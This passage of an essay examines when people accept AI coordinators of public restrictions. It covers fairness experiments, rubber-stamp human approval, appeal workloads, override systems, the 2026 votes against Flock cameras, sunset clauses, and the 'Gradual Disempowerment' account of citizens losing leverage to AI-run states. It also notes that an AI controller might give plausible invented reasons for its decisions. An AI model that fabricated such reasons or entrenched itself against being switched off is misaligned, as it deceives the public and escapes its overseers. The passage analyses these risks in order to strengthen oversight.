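A system could also monitor whether an emergency has ended, but the limits themselves can distort the measure it uses. Suppose the law ends the limits on the power line once the load has stayed below 301 kW for 30 evenings. The controller keeps the load at 300 kW, so the condition is met within a month, even if households still want 400 kW and the line would trip as soon as the limits ended. Similarly, infection rates may be low during a lockdown only because of the lockdown. Engineers would have to estimate what people would do without the limits, or lift the limits briefly to find out.

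Whoever runs the controller may also prefer the emergency to continue. The Cambridge board of health both declared the danger and ordered the remedy. An AI coordinator that estimated the danger would have a similar dual role, so residents would need someone independent to check its estimates.

Even a perfect estimate does not settle how much risk people should accept. Ending the limits might mean one blackout a year, which some households would accept in exchange for a hot dinner and others would not. The residents or their representatives should decide. Parliament kept a decision of this kind for itself in 1898 by setting the act that created the conscience clause to expire after five years. China's government dropped most uses of its health codes in December 2022, shortly after street protests against its Covid rules and while infections were rising.

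## Explanations, human control and appeal

Nobody told the bank customers in Zhengzhou why their health codes had turned red. People may resent the lack of an explanation as well as the restriction itself. Psychologists use the term procedural justice for the perceived fairness of how an authority makes a decision. It covers whether people can give their side, whether the decision-maker seems neutral and respectful, and whether anyone gives reasons.

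### Tyler and his critics

The best-known evidence comes from the American psychologist Tom Tyler, who interviewed 1,575 residents of Chicago by telephone in 1984 and about half of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people who felt the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to see the law as legitimate. People who saw the law as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed it. Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, highlight Tyler's finding that even people who came out worse off were willing to comply if they thought the process was fair.

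But this evidence mostly shows that the attitudes go together. Drivers who already respect the police may describe a traffic stop as fair for that reason, and drivers who were fined may call it unfair because of the fine. In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research and concluded that it had not yet shown that fairer treatment makes people more law-abiding. Field experiments have had mixed results. In Queensland, police at randomly chosen breath-test checkpoints followed a script that explained the test, and drivers there thought better of the police than drivers at ordinary checkpoints did. When Scottish police tried something similar, drivers' satisfaction fell.

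Outcomes also affect perceived legitimacy. Waldman and Martin cite studies of courts in which people who disagreed with the decisions tended to think the court less legitimate. A fair procedure may therefore help an AI coordinator gain acceptance, but it probably won't reconcile many people to a restriction they think is wrong.

### A budget decided by politicians, by an AI or by both

Most experiments on algorithmic decisions concern one person's parole or benefits. Waldman and Martin build on an experiment by Starke and Lünich that is closer to the case of an AI coordinator, because it concerned the European Union's annual budget, which affects everyone in the EU.

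In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel read about the budget and saw the same chart of how the EU divides its money. One group read that politicians decide the budget, as they do now. Another read about a possible future in which an AI system decides alone, and a third about one in which politicians choose among an AI system's proposals. Participants then rated the process on five-point scales. Compared with politicians deciding alone, the average ratings changed as follows:

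| | Politicians choose among AI proposals | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can take part and have influence | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| The process is fair and appropriate | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| The budget will achieve its goals | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| I accept the decision | about 0 | −0.35 |

Putting politicians in charge of the final choice made the process seem as fair as the existing one, but people still felt they had less say, even though the existing process scored only 1.9 out of 5 for participation. Participants also read that the AI would use all available data to deliver "optimal results", with no explanation of what optimal meant. Some may have objected to this undefined term, which resembles "discomfort" in the power line's statute. The participants were volunteers and were better educated than Germans in general.

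### Errors, data and an overseer

Waldman and Martin ran a vignette experiment, in which people judge short invented cases whose details vary at random. For each of 30 cases, participants used a slider from −100 to 100 to rate how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate." In one survey, 294 Americans rated decisions by a computer program, and in another, 305 rated the same kinds of decision by officials. The decisions ranged from which potholes to fix to which prisoners to release early, and between 10 and 50 percent of them were wrong.

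| Change in the case | Effect on a program's rating | Effect on officials' rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points more errors | −10.8 | −14.8 |
| Data from people's web browsing, instead of data collected for the purpose | −8.3 | −22.8 |
| Parole instead of potholes | −13.6 | −9.8 |
| A professional oversees the program, instead of citizens only receiving notice of it | +11.1 | |
| Neither notice nor an overseer, instead of notice | −23.0 | |

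When officials and programs made the same errors, people marked the officials down more. Another experiment found no sign that people hold algorithms to fundamentally different standards of fairness or efficiency, so this difference may not be general. On average, participants rated a program's decisions as clearly legitimate only at an error rate of 10 percent. At 20 percent, the average rating was about zero.

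The overseer made little difference for potholes but raised ratings by 17 points for police patrols and 19 for parole. With an overseer, programs scored higher on average than officials did, at 8.9 against −8.7. Raters were told only that the organisation hired a professional to oversee the decision, not whether this person could change anything. The stated error rates were the same with or without an overseer.

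### How much the person does

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, looked more closely at the person's role. They asked 1,598 Americans about admitting students to a school, settling refugees, and searching everyone in a small part of a city for weapons. Participants read one of four descriptions of who would decide, and rated fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7:

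| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An official who uses an algorithm and always makes their own analysis too | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| An official without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An official who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| An algorithm that nobody can override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants liked the first arrangement best largely because they expected it to be the most accurate. But the algorithm that nobody can override still scored lower when the researchers adjusted for expected accuracy. The differences are small, and even that algorithm scored above the middle of the scale. The fairness scores in the two middle rows do not differ significantly, so an official who mostly follows a machine seemed about as fair to participants as one who does all the work.

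Civil servants also seem to value human involvement. *AI in the Public Eye* describes an experiment in which 932 Finnish civil servants thought automated assessments in child welfare were considerably more legitimate when a person was involved and when the authority disclosed that it used an algorithm.

### Reasons, including empty ones

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested explanations on 4,250 people who resembled the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant read letters about a refugee's request to move, a mother's application for a daycare place and a student's application to a master's course. An official had signed the letters in one version, and in the other they said that the decision was fully automated. The letters gave no reason or one of four kinds of reason. The second column of this table shows how each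 kind might read on the power line, and the others show how much it raised fairness on a seven-point scale:

| Kind of reason | Example | Official | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | We set limits under the applicable regulations. | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | Limits depend on the line's capacity and each home's needs. | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | If you had charged your car after midnight, your limit would have been 3 kW. | +0.74 | +1.10 |
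| Cause | Your limit is 2.4 kW because you are charging a car and the line is 20 kW short. | +0.82 | +1.22 |

When neither decision came with a reason, people rated an automated decision 0.58 points lower than an official's. When both came with a reason, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. People also rated an automated decision with a reason about 0.6 points higher than an official's decision without one. Many offices still send decision letters that give no reason, so a government could improve how people see its decisions by explaining them, without using any AI.

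The extra 0.30 for the empty reason is less welcome, because "the applicable regulations" told people nothing about their case. Participants also couldn't tell whether a specific reason was true. A controller built on a large neural network might not be able to report its actual reasons, and a plausible invented reason could increase acceptance just as much. The experiment shows that specific reasons help people accept a decision, but an authority also owes them an explanation they can check.

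A hearing may also make an AI's decisions seem fairer. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people thought human judges were fairer than AI judges. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave people a hearing or made decisions that were easier to interpret.

### Comparing the gains

These experiments used different scales, but dividing each gain by the length of its scale (six points for a scale from 1 to 7) allows a rough comparison.

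| Experiment | Change | Gain | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henning and Langenbach | An automated decision gives its cause, instead of no reason | 1.22 of 6 | 20% |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | An official always makes their own analysis, instead of the algorithm deciding alone | 0.56 of 6 | 9% |
| Starke and Lünich | Politicians choose among AI proposals, instead of AI deciding alone (acceptance) | 0.37 of 4 | 9% |
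| Waldman and Martin | An overseer, instead of notice alone | 11.1 of 200 | 6% |
| Waldman and Martin | 10 percentage points fewer errors | 10.8 of 200 | 5% |
| Henning and Langenbach | An automated decision gives an empty reason, instead of none | 0.30 of 6 | 5% |

Giving a specific reason ranks highest, but partly because the alternative was a bare refusal. The experiments also differed in country, question and type of decision, so small differences in the last column mean little. Accuracy matters more than its row suggests when a system makes many errors. Cutting errors from 50 to 10 percent raised the average rating by about 43 points, or more than a fifth of the scale. That experiment didn't test error rates below 10 percent, so it cannot show what people would think of a controller that improved from 2 percent to 1.

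*What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (Haim and Yogev, 2025) broadly supports the earlier findings on reasons and human involvement. In a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a proposal at once to see which ones people respond to, 1,213 American adults each judged five proposals for using an algorithm in a government programme. Proposals were more acceptable if they included notice, a hearing, an explanation and a person involved in the decision. Accuracy mattered most when participants judged efficiency, and the policy area mattered most when they judged fairness and acceptability.

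Another recent survey experiment found that even a favourable description of AI in public administration made people feel they had less control over democratic decisions. Trust fell sharply when the description emphasised that citizens could not assess or challenge the system, or easily go back to doing without it.

German studies differ on how much an algorithm's performance matters to people. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* reports two conjoint studies in which more than 3,000 people were willing to give up both transparency and stakeholder involvement in an algorithm's design for small gains in effectiveness. In *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters* (Wenzelburger, König and colleagues, 2022), 2,661 respondents judged algorithms for predicting burglaries and detecting skin cancer. Performance influenced their judgments much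 less than trust in the organisation using the algorithm and the personal importance of the problem.

The format of the questions may explain part of this disagreement. In a conjoint study, people see variants with different levels of effectiveness and can compare them. Wenzelburger and colleagues showed each person one of two performance levels, chosen at random, and someone who sees a single figure may not know whether it is good. Their finding about trust is also a correlation, and people who like the police may simply like whatever the police use. If trust matters this much, a government that has lost it will gain little by buying a better controller.

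Researchers also disagree about whether human involvement makes up for an AI system's other faults. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people in the United Kingdom to choose between systems for issuing visas and parking permits. Greater human involvement tended to raise acceptance, but it hardly changed how much people minded inaccuracy, high cost or the sharing of their data. When officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, people preferred them to be less involved. An appeals system raised acceptance and perceived fairness.

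*When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?* may report the most discouraging result for an AI coordinator. In its experiments, which were part of a national American survey, people accepted algorithms more readily for decisions that assist than for decisions that punish, and for judgements about groups than about individuals. Setting the same limit for everyone, based on the power line's capacity, doesn't involve judging individuals. People would probably most resist a controller that cuts a household's power because the household resembles past cheats, since this both punishes and judges an individual.

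### Opinion surveys

Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024), in *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, asked 17,000 people in 16 developed countries about eight possible reasons for governments to use algorithms and AI, such as spending public money better and keeping officials' biases out of decisions. Overall, 55.6 percent accepted more than half of the reasons, ranging from 44.3 percent in France to 67.2 percent in Italy. Support was lower among women and people on low incomes, and higher among older and more educated people. People on the right were drawn more to efficiency, and people on the left to fairness.

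Surveys on a different question found much less support for algorithmic decisions. Sidhu and colleagues describe a 2019 survey in several European countries in which 16 percent preferred to be judged by algorithms because algorithms are objective, while 64 percent felt uneasy about this and preferred to be judged by people. In another survey that year, one in four Europeans said they would let an AI make important decisions about running their country.

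Someone can agree that reducing bias is a good reason to use AI and still not want an AI to judge them. A government that wants to claim public support can therefore choose a survey question that shows it. These surveys are also several years old in a field that changes quickly, and none asked whether people would accept a particular limit on their own electricity or travel.

### The limits of invented cases

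The participants in these experiments didn't bear the consequences of the decisions they judged. They read about a mother who didn't get a daycare place without having to find childcare themselves, and they didn't have to obey the decisions they rated as legitimate. In Stockholm, people's opinions of the congestion charge before it began, when it was still unfamiliar, were a poor guide to what they thought after paying it for months.

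Most of the cases also concern one person's application or sentence. A mother who wants a daycare place may regard the decision as a matter between her and the council, but a household that accepts a 3 kW limit also needs to know that its neighbours are keeping to theirs. These experiments provide almost no evidence about this. The EU budget and weapons search cases are more like the household's, but nobody in them had to rely on anyone else's restraint.

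One field experiment exposed people to a real decision by an algorithm. Starting in February 2023, researchers hired more than 1,500 American online workers and told them that either an algorithm or a person had assigned their task. Some got a $3 task that most people would want, and others got a duller one for $1. Having an algorithm as a boss affected how well people worked and how much time they spent, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed support for AI in public policy, whichever task people got. Reading about the good or bad effects of AI did change people's views, even when the information contradicted their earlier views, and the change was still there days later.

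This is some reason to doubt that people will come to accept an AI coordinator just because they get used to AI elsewhere. Stockholm's drivers changed their minds after living with the restriction itself. The workers had only a couple of dollars at stake, so a real limit on their heating might have affected their politics more.

### Approval without control

Officials could satisfy many of the people in these experiments by having someone approve whatever the AI proposes. Suppose a city of one million households uses a controller that sets a new limit for each home every hour, and 1,000 officials must approve the limits. Each official would have to approve 24,000 limits a day, or one every 1.2 seconds of an eight-hour shift. They could legally refuse any limit, but in practice they would have to approve whatever the controller set.

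Such approval can still raise perceived legitimacy, because the public can easily see that an official exists but not what the official does. People may assume that someone has checked the facts or that somebody can be blamed. In Waldman and Martin's experiment, one line about a professional overseer raised perceived legitimacy about as much as removing ten wrong decisions from every hundred. The effect was largest in serious cases such as parole, where a false sense of safety would do the most harm.

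People care how much an official relies on an algorithm when they are told about it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated fairness at 5.20 when the official always made a separate analysis and 4.84 when the official usually relied on the algorithm. But this gives an authority a reason to promise separate analysis while officials usually rely on the algorithm, which is much cheaper.

Even conscientious officials tend to go along with a computer's suggestion, especially when they are busy and have no other information. If the AI system wrongly records a home as empty and the official sees only its summary, nothing on the screen shows the mistake. Officials need time, independent information and the power to refuse without having to justify every delay if they are to have real control.

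A city can test whether officials have real control over an AI system's limits by slipping in some that are known to be wrong, without letting them take effect. If officials catch 90 out of 100, their review is a meaningful check. If they catch only five, the city should stop telling residents that a person checks every decision. Counting refusals alone is a poor test, because officials who refuse one limit in a thousand may be reviewing a very good system or may not be looking.

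### Appeals for a million households

A right of appeal avoids the need to check everything, because officials look only at the decisions people contest. Even so, the numbers are large. If people contest 1 percent of the controller's 24 million daily limits, the city has to carry out 240,000 reviews a day. At 15 minutes each, that takes

240,000 × 0.25 = 60,000 hours a day,

which means 7,500 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. If each reviewer works 220 days a year, the city needs about 12,400 of them, or one for every 80 households.

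They would also be too late. If the controller posts the 6 p.m. limits at 5 p.m. and 1 percent of households appeal, the city would need 2,500 reviewers working at once to decide all 10,000 appeals within the hour. Otherwise most households would get a decision after dinner, when the reviewer can only offer a refund.

One percent may be far too high, since the average household would then appeal about 88 times a year. It may also be too low, because households could use software to contest every limit automatically. If one household in 20 did so, the city would face 1.2 million appeals a day. A fee would discourage automatic appeals, but it would also discourage poor households with good grounds for appeal.

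The city could reduce the load much more by letting households contest the record behind a limit instead of the limit itself. A household whose home is wrongly recorded as empty will keep getting bad limits every hour, but one correction to the record fixes every later limit. If 1 percent of households contested their record each month, the city would have 10,000 reviews, or 2,500 hours of work, which about 17 full-time reviewers could do. With about 68 reviewers, it could spend an hour on each case.

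Auditors could also review the policy as a whole. Each month they might check 3,000 randomly chosen limits against the published method. At 15 minutes per limit, this would take about five full-time staff. If 1 percent of limits were wrong, they could expect to find about 30 mistakes, enough to notice a pattern. Correcting the method would then help everyone affected, including people who never complain because they are busy, don't speak the language or have given up on officials.

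But a policy review can easily miss a rare and serious mistake. Suppose the controller fails to recognise 20 homes with dialysis machines. The chance that a sample of 3,000 limits from different homes includes even one of them is

1 − (1 − 20/1,000,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.06.

The patients would learn of the mistake the first time their power fell too low, so the city would still need an urgent line for cases where waiting is dangerous. If it received 100 such calls between 5 and 6 p.m., and each took ten minutes, 17 people could answer them all in time.

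If the city reviewed only the policy, a household that asked about its own limit would hear only that the method had passed an audit. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, general reasons of this kind raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions by less than half as much as reasons about the person's own case. The household would also have no chance to raise something the auditors hadn't considered.

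An AI could hear all 240,000 appeals and answer each one within minutes. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that many people would value such a hearing. But if the controller reviewed its own limits, it would probably repeat any mistake in its data or method, and a polite hearing would make the mistake look more legitimate. A better reviewer would be a separate system that has access to independent meter readings and is run by someone other than the controller's operator. It could correct clear errors at once and send a person any appeal it would otherwise refuse. If that were 5 percent of the 240,000, people would still have to handle 12,000 cases a day, so the city would probably need to combine this system with appeals against the record.

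The reviewers also need the power to change the method. If hundreds of households win appeals on the same grounds, the controller is probably making the same mistake in homes that did not appeal. The city should then have to correct the rule for every household, whether or not it appealed.

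## Withdrawing consent: overrides, expiry dates and repeal

A household that wins every appeal may still no longer want to live under a controller. The option to withdraw also helps show whether it consents, since staying when it could easily leave is some evidence that it accepts the terms. Staying is no evidence of this if the household, like Hume's passenger at sea, cannot leave.

One person can withdraw for an evening by overriding a limit. A community can withdraw altogether, by repealing the scheme or letting it expire.

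### The Colorado thermostats

On 30 August 2022, a hot day in Colorado, about 22,000 customers of the electricity company Xcel Energy could not turn down their thermostats. They had joined a programme that paid them $100 for enrolling and $25 a year to let Xcel raise the temperature setting in their homes when demand was high. Customers could normally override the change, but this time their thermostats showed a message about an energy emergency and stayed locked for hours. Denver7, a local television station, reported in *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* (2022) that some homes reached 88°F (31°C).

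Xcel said that an outage in Pueblo had coincided with the heat, and that this was the first time in the programme's six years that it had blocked the override. A manager pointed out that customers had chosen to join. One customer told the station that to him an emergency meant a danger to life, such as a wildfire.

The customers had agreed to give up some control for money, and they could still leave the programme afterwards. But the overrides had worked for six years, so customers had good reason to think they could refuse on any particular day, and the company alone decided when they couldn't.

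Xcel kept the programme, and in 2024 Colorado's legislature told the company to propose a "virtual power plant", a network of home batteries, thermostats and other devices that a utility can call on much like a power station. Other governments have written the terms of remote control into law. Since 2022, home car chargers sold in Great Britain have had to let the owner override their off-peak setting. In Germany, network operators have been able since January 2024 to turn down newly installed car chargers and heat pumps when the local grid is close to overloading. The household cannot refuse, but it pays lower network fees and the operator must normally leave the device at least 4.2 kW.

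An override is hardest to provide when people most want it. The street's line can handle only ten overrides at once. If each household has a 5 percent chance of pressing the button on an ordinary evening, independently of the others, more than ten households will press it on about one evening in 87. That rises to nine evenings in ten if freezing weather increases each household's chance to 15 percent.

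The controller could make room by cutting everyone else a little more. If 15 households take 4 kW each, they use 60 kW, and the other 85 can have

(300 − 60) / 85 ≈ 2.8 kW.

When few households override, the others lose less than 0.2 kW each, which seems reasonable if it lets anyone refuse on a bad night. But if 40 households override, the other 60 get only 2.3 kW each, and more of them will want to override too. Giving everyone an override therefore works only if most people don't use it. Germany's guaranteed minimum gives households less freedom but is easier to maintain in an emergency.

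### Voting out the number-plate readers

An automated number-plate reader photographs every passing car and stores the plate, the car's appearance, the time and the place in a database that police can search. Drivers cannot override the reader, so they have to persuade their town to remove it. The reader doesn't forbid anything, so it resembles only the part of an enforcement system that detects violations. But many American towns reconsidered their readers in 2026, and their decisions show how the public can withdraw consent to an AI system that is already running.

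Most of the disputes concern one company, Flock Safety. KETR's *Wylie is getting 'DeFlocked'* (2026) reports that the company has installed more than 120,000 cameras, and that by August a campaign group had counted at least 100 cities that had switched off their cameras or cancelled their contracts.

The police have a serious case for keeping the cameras. In League City, a suburb of Houston, they said the cameras had helped with 305 criminal investigations in a year, including homicides, and led to the recovery of $1 million in stolen property, according to Community Impact's *League City voters could decide whether Flock cameras are used* (2026). CAI's *Calls intensify in Barnstable to take down Flock cameras* (2026) reports that a detective in Barnstable, Massachusetts, said they had shown which way a suicidal man with two handguns had driven. These accounts don't show how many of the cases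 police would have solved anyway, but getting a lead an hour sooner could save a missing person's life.

Opponents mostly object to the other uses the database allows. Infobae's *Los votantes de una ciudad de Texas ordenaron apagar las cámaras* (2026) describes an officer in Missouri who was charged with using the cameras to stalk his former wife, and another in Texas who went to prison for a similar offence. Many residents also fear that federal agents will use the records to find immigrants. A town can discipline its own officers, but it has much less control over other agencies that search its data. League City's mayor, Nick Long, called the cameras useful but said in FOX 26's *League City Flock camera vote* that he wasn't convinced the city had worked out how to stop outside abuse.

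Four places withdrew in different ways:

| Place | Who decided | What they decided | What could bring cameras back |
|---|---|---|---|
| League City, Texas | Voters, in an advisory referendum | About 54% against the city's 55 cameras | A new council decision |
| York, Maine | Voters, on a citizens' initiative | Immediate ban on the town's readers | Another vote by residents |
| Tempe, Arizona | City council, 6–1 | Ban on city departments using or funding readers | A later council vote |
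| Santa Barbara, California | City council, 5–2 | No readers during a policy review that could take a year or more | A council decision after the review |

Like Gothenburg's vote on its congestion charge, which politicians overrode, League City's vote was not legally binding. The council had at first planned to decide after seeing the result, and one member had called the vote a "straw poll". But in mid-October it passed a resolution committing the city to disable the cameras within 72 hours if voters rejected them, according to Houston Public Media's *League City to disable Flock cameras if voters reject them in November* (2026). The 72 hours would start when the result was officially confirmed on 17 November. Long didn't wait for the confirmation, and city staff began putting bags over the cameras two days after the election.

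About 46,400 people voted, so the two sides were roughly 3,700 votes apart. The council had committed itself beforehand, so it could not treat a narrow result as permission to do what it preferred.

The bags stopped the collection of new data at once, but the old records and the contract remained. FOX 26's *League City to remove Flock license plate cameras* quotes the city's statement that police and outside agencies delete old records after 30 days unless they are evidence in a case. The city also had to find a way out of its contract and hadn't said how much it would owe. Voters hadn't had a clear price either, since before the election Long put the yearly cost at $120,000 and the police put it at $175,000.

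York's four cameras had been running for just over a year. Its measure also requires voters to approve any future surveillance technology, according to The Post Millennial's *Midterm voters reject Flock surveillance cameras amid privacy concerns*. That requirement may matter more than the ban itself because it shifts the burden from residents, who had to organise a campaign to get the first cameras removed, to officials, who will have to win a vote to install new ones.

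Tempe had shut its network down in August, and in October the council made the shutdown permanent over the objections of the police chief and the police union. FOX 10's *Tempe becomes first Arizona city to ban automated license plate reader cameras* (2026) reports that city employees who break the ban can lose their jobs or face civil or criminal penalties. Santa Barbara's council, which had already ended its contract with Flock and was considering another supplier, chose to review its rules in public before signing a new contract. One councillor who voted against the delay worried that people were confusing the city's programme with national controversies, and the Santa Barbara Independent reports that nobody had documented any misuse by local police.

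Nobody at Santa Barbara's hearings spoke in favour of the cameras, but about 46 percent of League City voters wanted to keep theirs. WKBW's *Village of Fredonia weighing possible shutdown of controversial Flock cameras* reports that in a national poll in August, most Republicans and people aged 55 and over supported the technology, but only 21 percent of people aged 18 to 34 did. Hearings attract people who feel strongly, so a council learns much more from a ballot about whether the public has withdrawn its support.

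### Whether anyone had asked first

A resident of Monroe, Ohio, told her council that the cameras were a "digital dragnet we never consented to", WCPO reports. Residents of many other places could make the same complaint. League City's police began installing cameras in December 2022, but the city could not call a referendum on them until it changed its charter in 2025. Some of Barnstable's councillors learned from the media that their town owned cameras. Nantucket installed its cameras in 2021 without putting them on the Select Board's agenda, according to Creed in *Town Officials Address Flock Cameras In Lengthy Statement*. Reports on York, Tempe and Santa Barbara mention no public vote before installation, though officials may have consulted people in other ways.

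Flock's sales methods help to explain this. WVXU's *How Flock Safety broke into Northern Kentucky* (2026) found that the company offered free trials and starter systems cheap enough for police to accept without asking elected officials. When a police captain in Newport later asked his city to buy the cameras, he followed an outline Flock had sent him. All five police departments whose emails WVXU obtained have since paused or ended their relationship with the company. Flock saved time by avoiding public approval at the start, but it had little public support when the scandals came.

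Whether officials were consulted can itself be disputed. Trustees in Fredonia, New York, complained that nobody had consulted them. The mayor replied that three of them had not yet been in office, and that he had told the previous board about two cameras for the village parks. Even if he was right, telling the board this did not amount to asking residents about a searchable record of their journeys.

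Wellfleet, Massachusetts, banned Flock cameras before it had any. A resident proposed the ban, and a town meeting of 211 people passed it almost unanimously in October, according to CAI's *Wellfleet voters banned Flock cameras before they ever came to town* (2026). The town therefore had no contract to break and no data to delete. But its residents were judging something they had never tried, and Stockholm's drivers changed their minds about the congestion charge after trying it. A town can withdraw only its own permission, so the ban does not stop state or federal police from putting up their own cameras.

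The threat of withdrawal can improve a system even where people keep it. In August, Flock cut its data storage period for new customers from 30 days to seven and began requiring a case code for searches. Cleveland extended its contract but restricted searches linked to immigration. Customers who could not leave would probably have had more trouble getting these changes.

### Laws that expire

Repealing an existing system requires somebody to organise against it. A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so the system's supporters have to organise to keep it.

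Suppose 45 of the hundred households want to end the controller, 40 want to keep it and 15 don't vote, and any change to the rules needs 51 votes. Without an expiry date, the controller stays because its opponents are six votes short of repealing it. If it has an expiry date, it ends because its supporters are 11 votes short of renewing it. A side with 51 votes would win either way, so an expiry date changes the outcome only when neither side has that many, although it may also make people reconsider the question.

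Colorado passed the first general sunset law for government agencies in 1976, and about 35 other American states followed. In *Sunset* (1990), a survey of their experience, the political scientist Richard Kearney found that about a third of these states had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took a lot of staff time and seldom ended an important agency. Texas has kept its system, under which most agencies expire about every 12 years unless the legislature renews them. A permanent commission with its own staff first studies each agency and recommends changes. Texas has abolished about 40 agencies outright since 1977, but more often an agency survives with new rules.

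In national security law, expiry dates have forced votes on powers that many legislators knew too little about. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers and set 16 of them to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two. Many members voted on these extensions without knowing that the government was secretly using one of the two powers to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the collection in 2013. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then passed a law that ended the bulk collection.

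Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit and a vote every six months. The House of Commons renewed it by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March. MPs could only accept or reject the temporary powers as a whole, so an MP who objected to one of them had to vote against sick pay too. Most of England's lockdown rules came from a different law, passed in 1984, and would have continued even if MPs had voted against renewal.

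Expiry dates can also give a minority too much power. In 2017 a political fight in Texas blocked the bill to extend the state's medical licensing board past its expiry date. Hardly anyone wanted to abolish the board, but the governor had to call a special session to save it. On the street, the few households whose votes would decide a renewal could demand higher limits for themselves in exchange for their support.

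Contracts have expiry dates too, and towns have begun to use them. The council in Wylie, Texas, voted 7–0 to stop its contract with Flock from renewing automatically. East Greenbush, near Albany, voted 3–2 to keep its cameras, but two of the three members in favor want to collect data on their use before the contract expires at the end of 2027 (WAMC, *Albany suburb to keep Flock cameras after narrow town board vote*, 2026). That could become a real review if the town decides now what to measure and doesn't rely on Flock to measure it. Arizona's Proposition 319 requires votes every ten years, which may be too rare for software that changes every few months. Barnstable's contract has a worse problem if, as a councillor there says, Flock can change the terms by updating its website, without telling the town.

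### Why a better coordinator is harder to leave

League City could withdraw by putting bags over a few dozen cameras because nobody relied on the cameras in daily life. The hundred households could not simply switch off a controller that keeps their line from tripping. As a coordinator becomes more useful, people have more to lose by switching it off, and the alternatives may disappear.

By the time the public withdraws its consent to an AI system, the people who know how to manage without it may be gone. A study of Polish endoscopy clinics gives an idea of how quickly skill can fade. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the clinics introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The share in which doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth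 fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The doctors' patients or workload may have changed, so the tool may not explain the whole drop. But these were experienced doctors who still did the job every week, and an engineer who hasn't balanced a power line by hand for ten years would probably have lost more skill.

Other people also make decisions that depend on the coordinator. Suppose it works so well that the electricity company connects another 20 homes to the line. The street could not go back to the old fixed limit of 3 kW per home, because that would now allow a load of 360 kW, more than the line can carry. The fallback would have to be 2.5 kW, which is lower than the limit before the controller arrived. Each new connection would make the controller harder to remove, although nobody had voted to make it permanent.

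People may also stop asking whether they want the system. Stone and Mittelstadt call this "embeddedness" and cite *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020) by the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen. Culpepper and Thelen argue that consumers who rely on a platform such as Amazon every day become its political allies, because they see regulation as a threat to their convenience. They also think this support can weaken when a scandal leads people to think as citizens instead of customers.

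The number-plate readers fit the second part of this argument better than the first. They had been on the streets for years, and people began to object in large numbers only when reports of misuse spread. But the readers gave drivers no daily convenience. A household that gets a hot dinner from the controller every evening has a reason to dismiss the first reports of abuse, and whoever runs the controller would benefit from the household's habit of not asking questions.

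### When a state needs its citizens less

So far the obstacles have been practical. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a political one. Their argument about the state runs roughly as follows:

1. States serve their citizens partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI may come to do much of this work more cheaply than people can.
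3. A state that can raise money, keep order and run its services without most of its citizens has less reason to respond to them.
4. Citizens could therefore lose their influence gradually, even if no AI system seeks power and nobody stages a coup.

They add that the economy, culture and the state influence each other, so a loss of human influence in one can speed up the loss in the others. For example, companies that earn their money from AI could use that money to shape the law.

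Contingent consent would give citizens much less leverage if an AI system could enforce restrictions without their cooperation. Levi's conscripts could bargain because the army needed them, whereas a controller that can switch off households' ovens doesn't need their cooperation. Households may still have a vote, but it has no effect unless someone carries out the result.

Critics can reply that political power doesn't depend only on usefulness. Pensioners rarely work or fight, yet governments are careful not to offend them, because they vote. Laws, courts and habits of fair treatment can also outlast the bargains that produced them. This is a good reason to doubt that people must lose influence as soon as their labour loses its value, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep it. Pensioners' votes count because the state's officials, police and soldiers are people, most of whom would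 refuse to ignore an election. Replacing those people would remove that protection.

Countries that depend on oil revenue provide a partial test, since their governments can raise money without taxing many people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state needs its citizens' money less. But even oil states need people to staff their offices and police their streets, so they don't test the more extreme case that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

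AI could also make citizens stronger. A group of residents with a capable AI could audit the controller, draft a better rule and organise a vote in a weekend. Whether that offsets the state's advantage depends partly on who controls the electricity, the police and the data, and nobody can yet measure the balance. The towns that removed their cameras in 2026 show that local officials still respond to voters, but the police in those towns could do without the cameras.

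### What a working fallback needs

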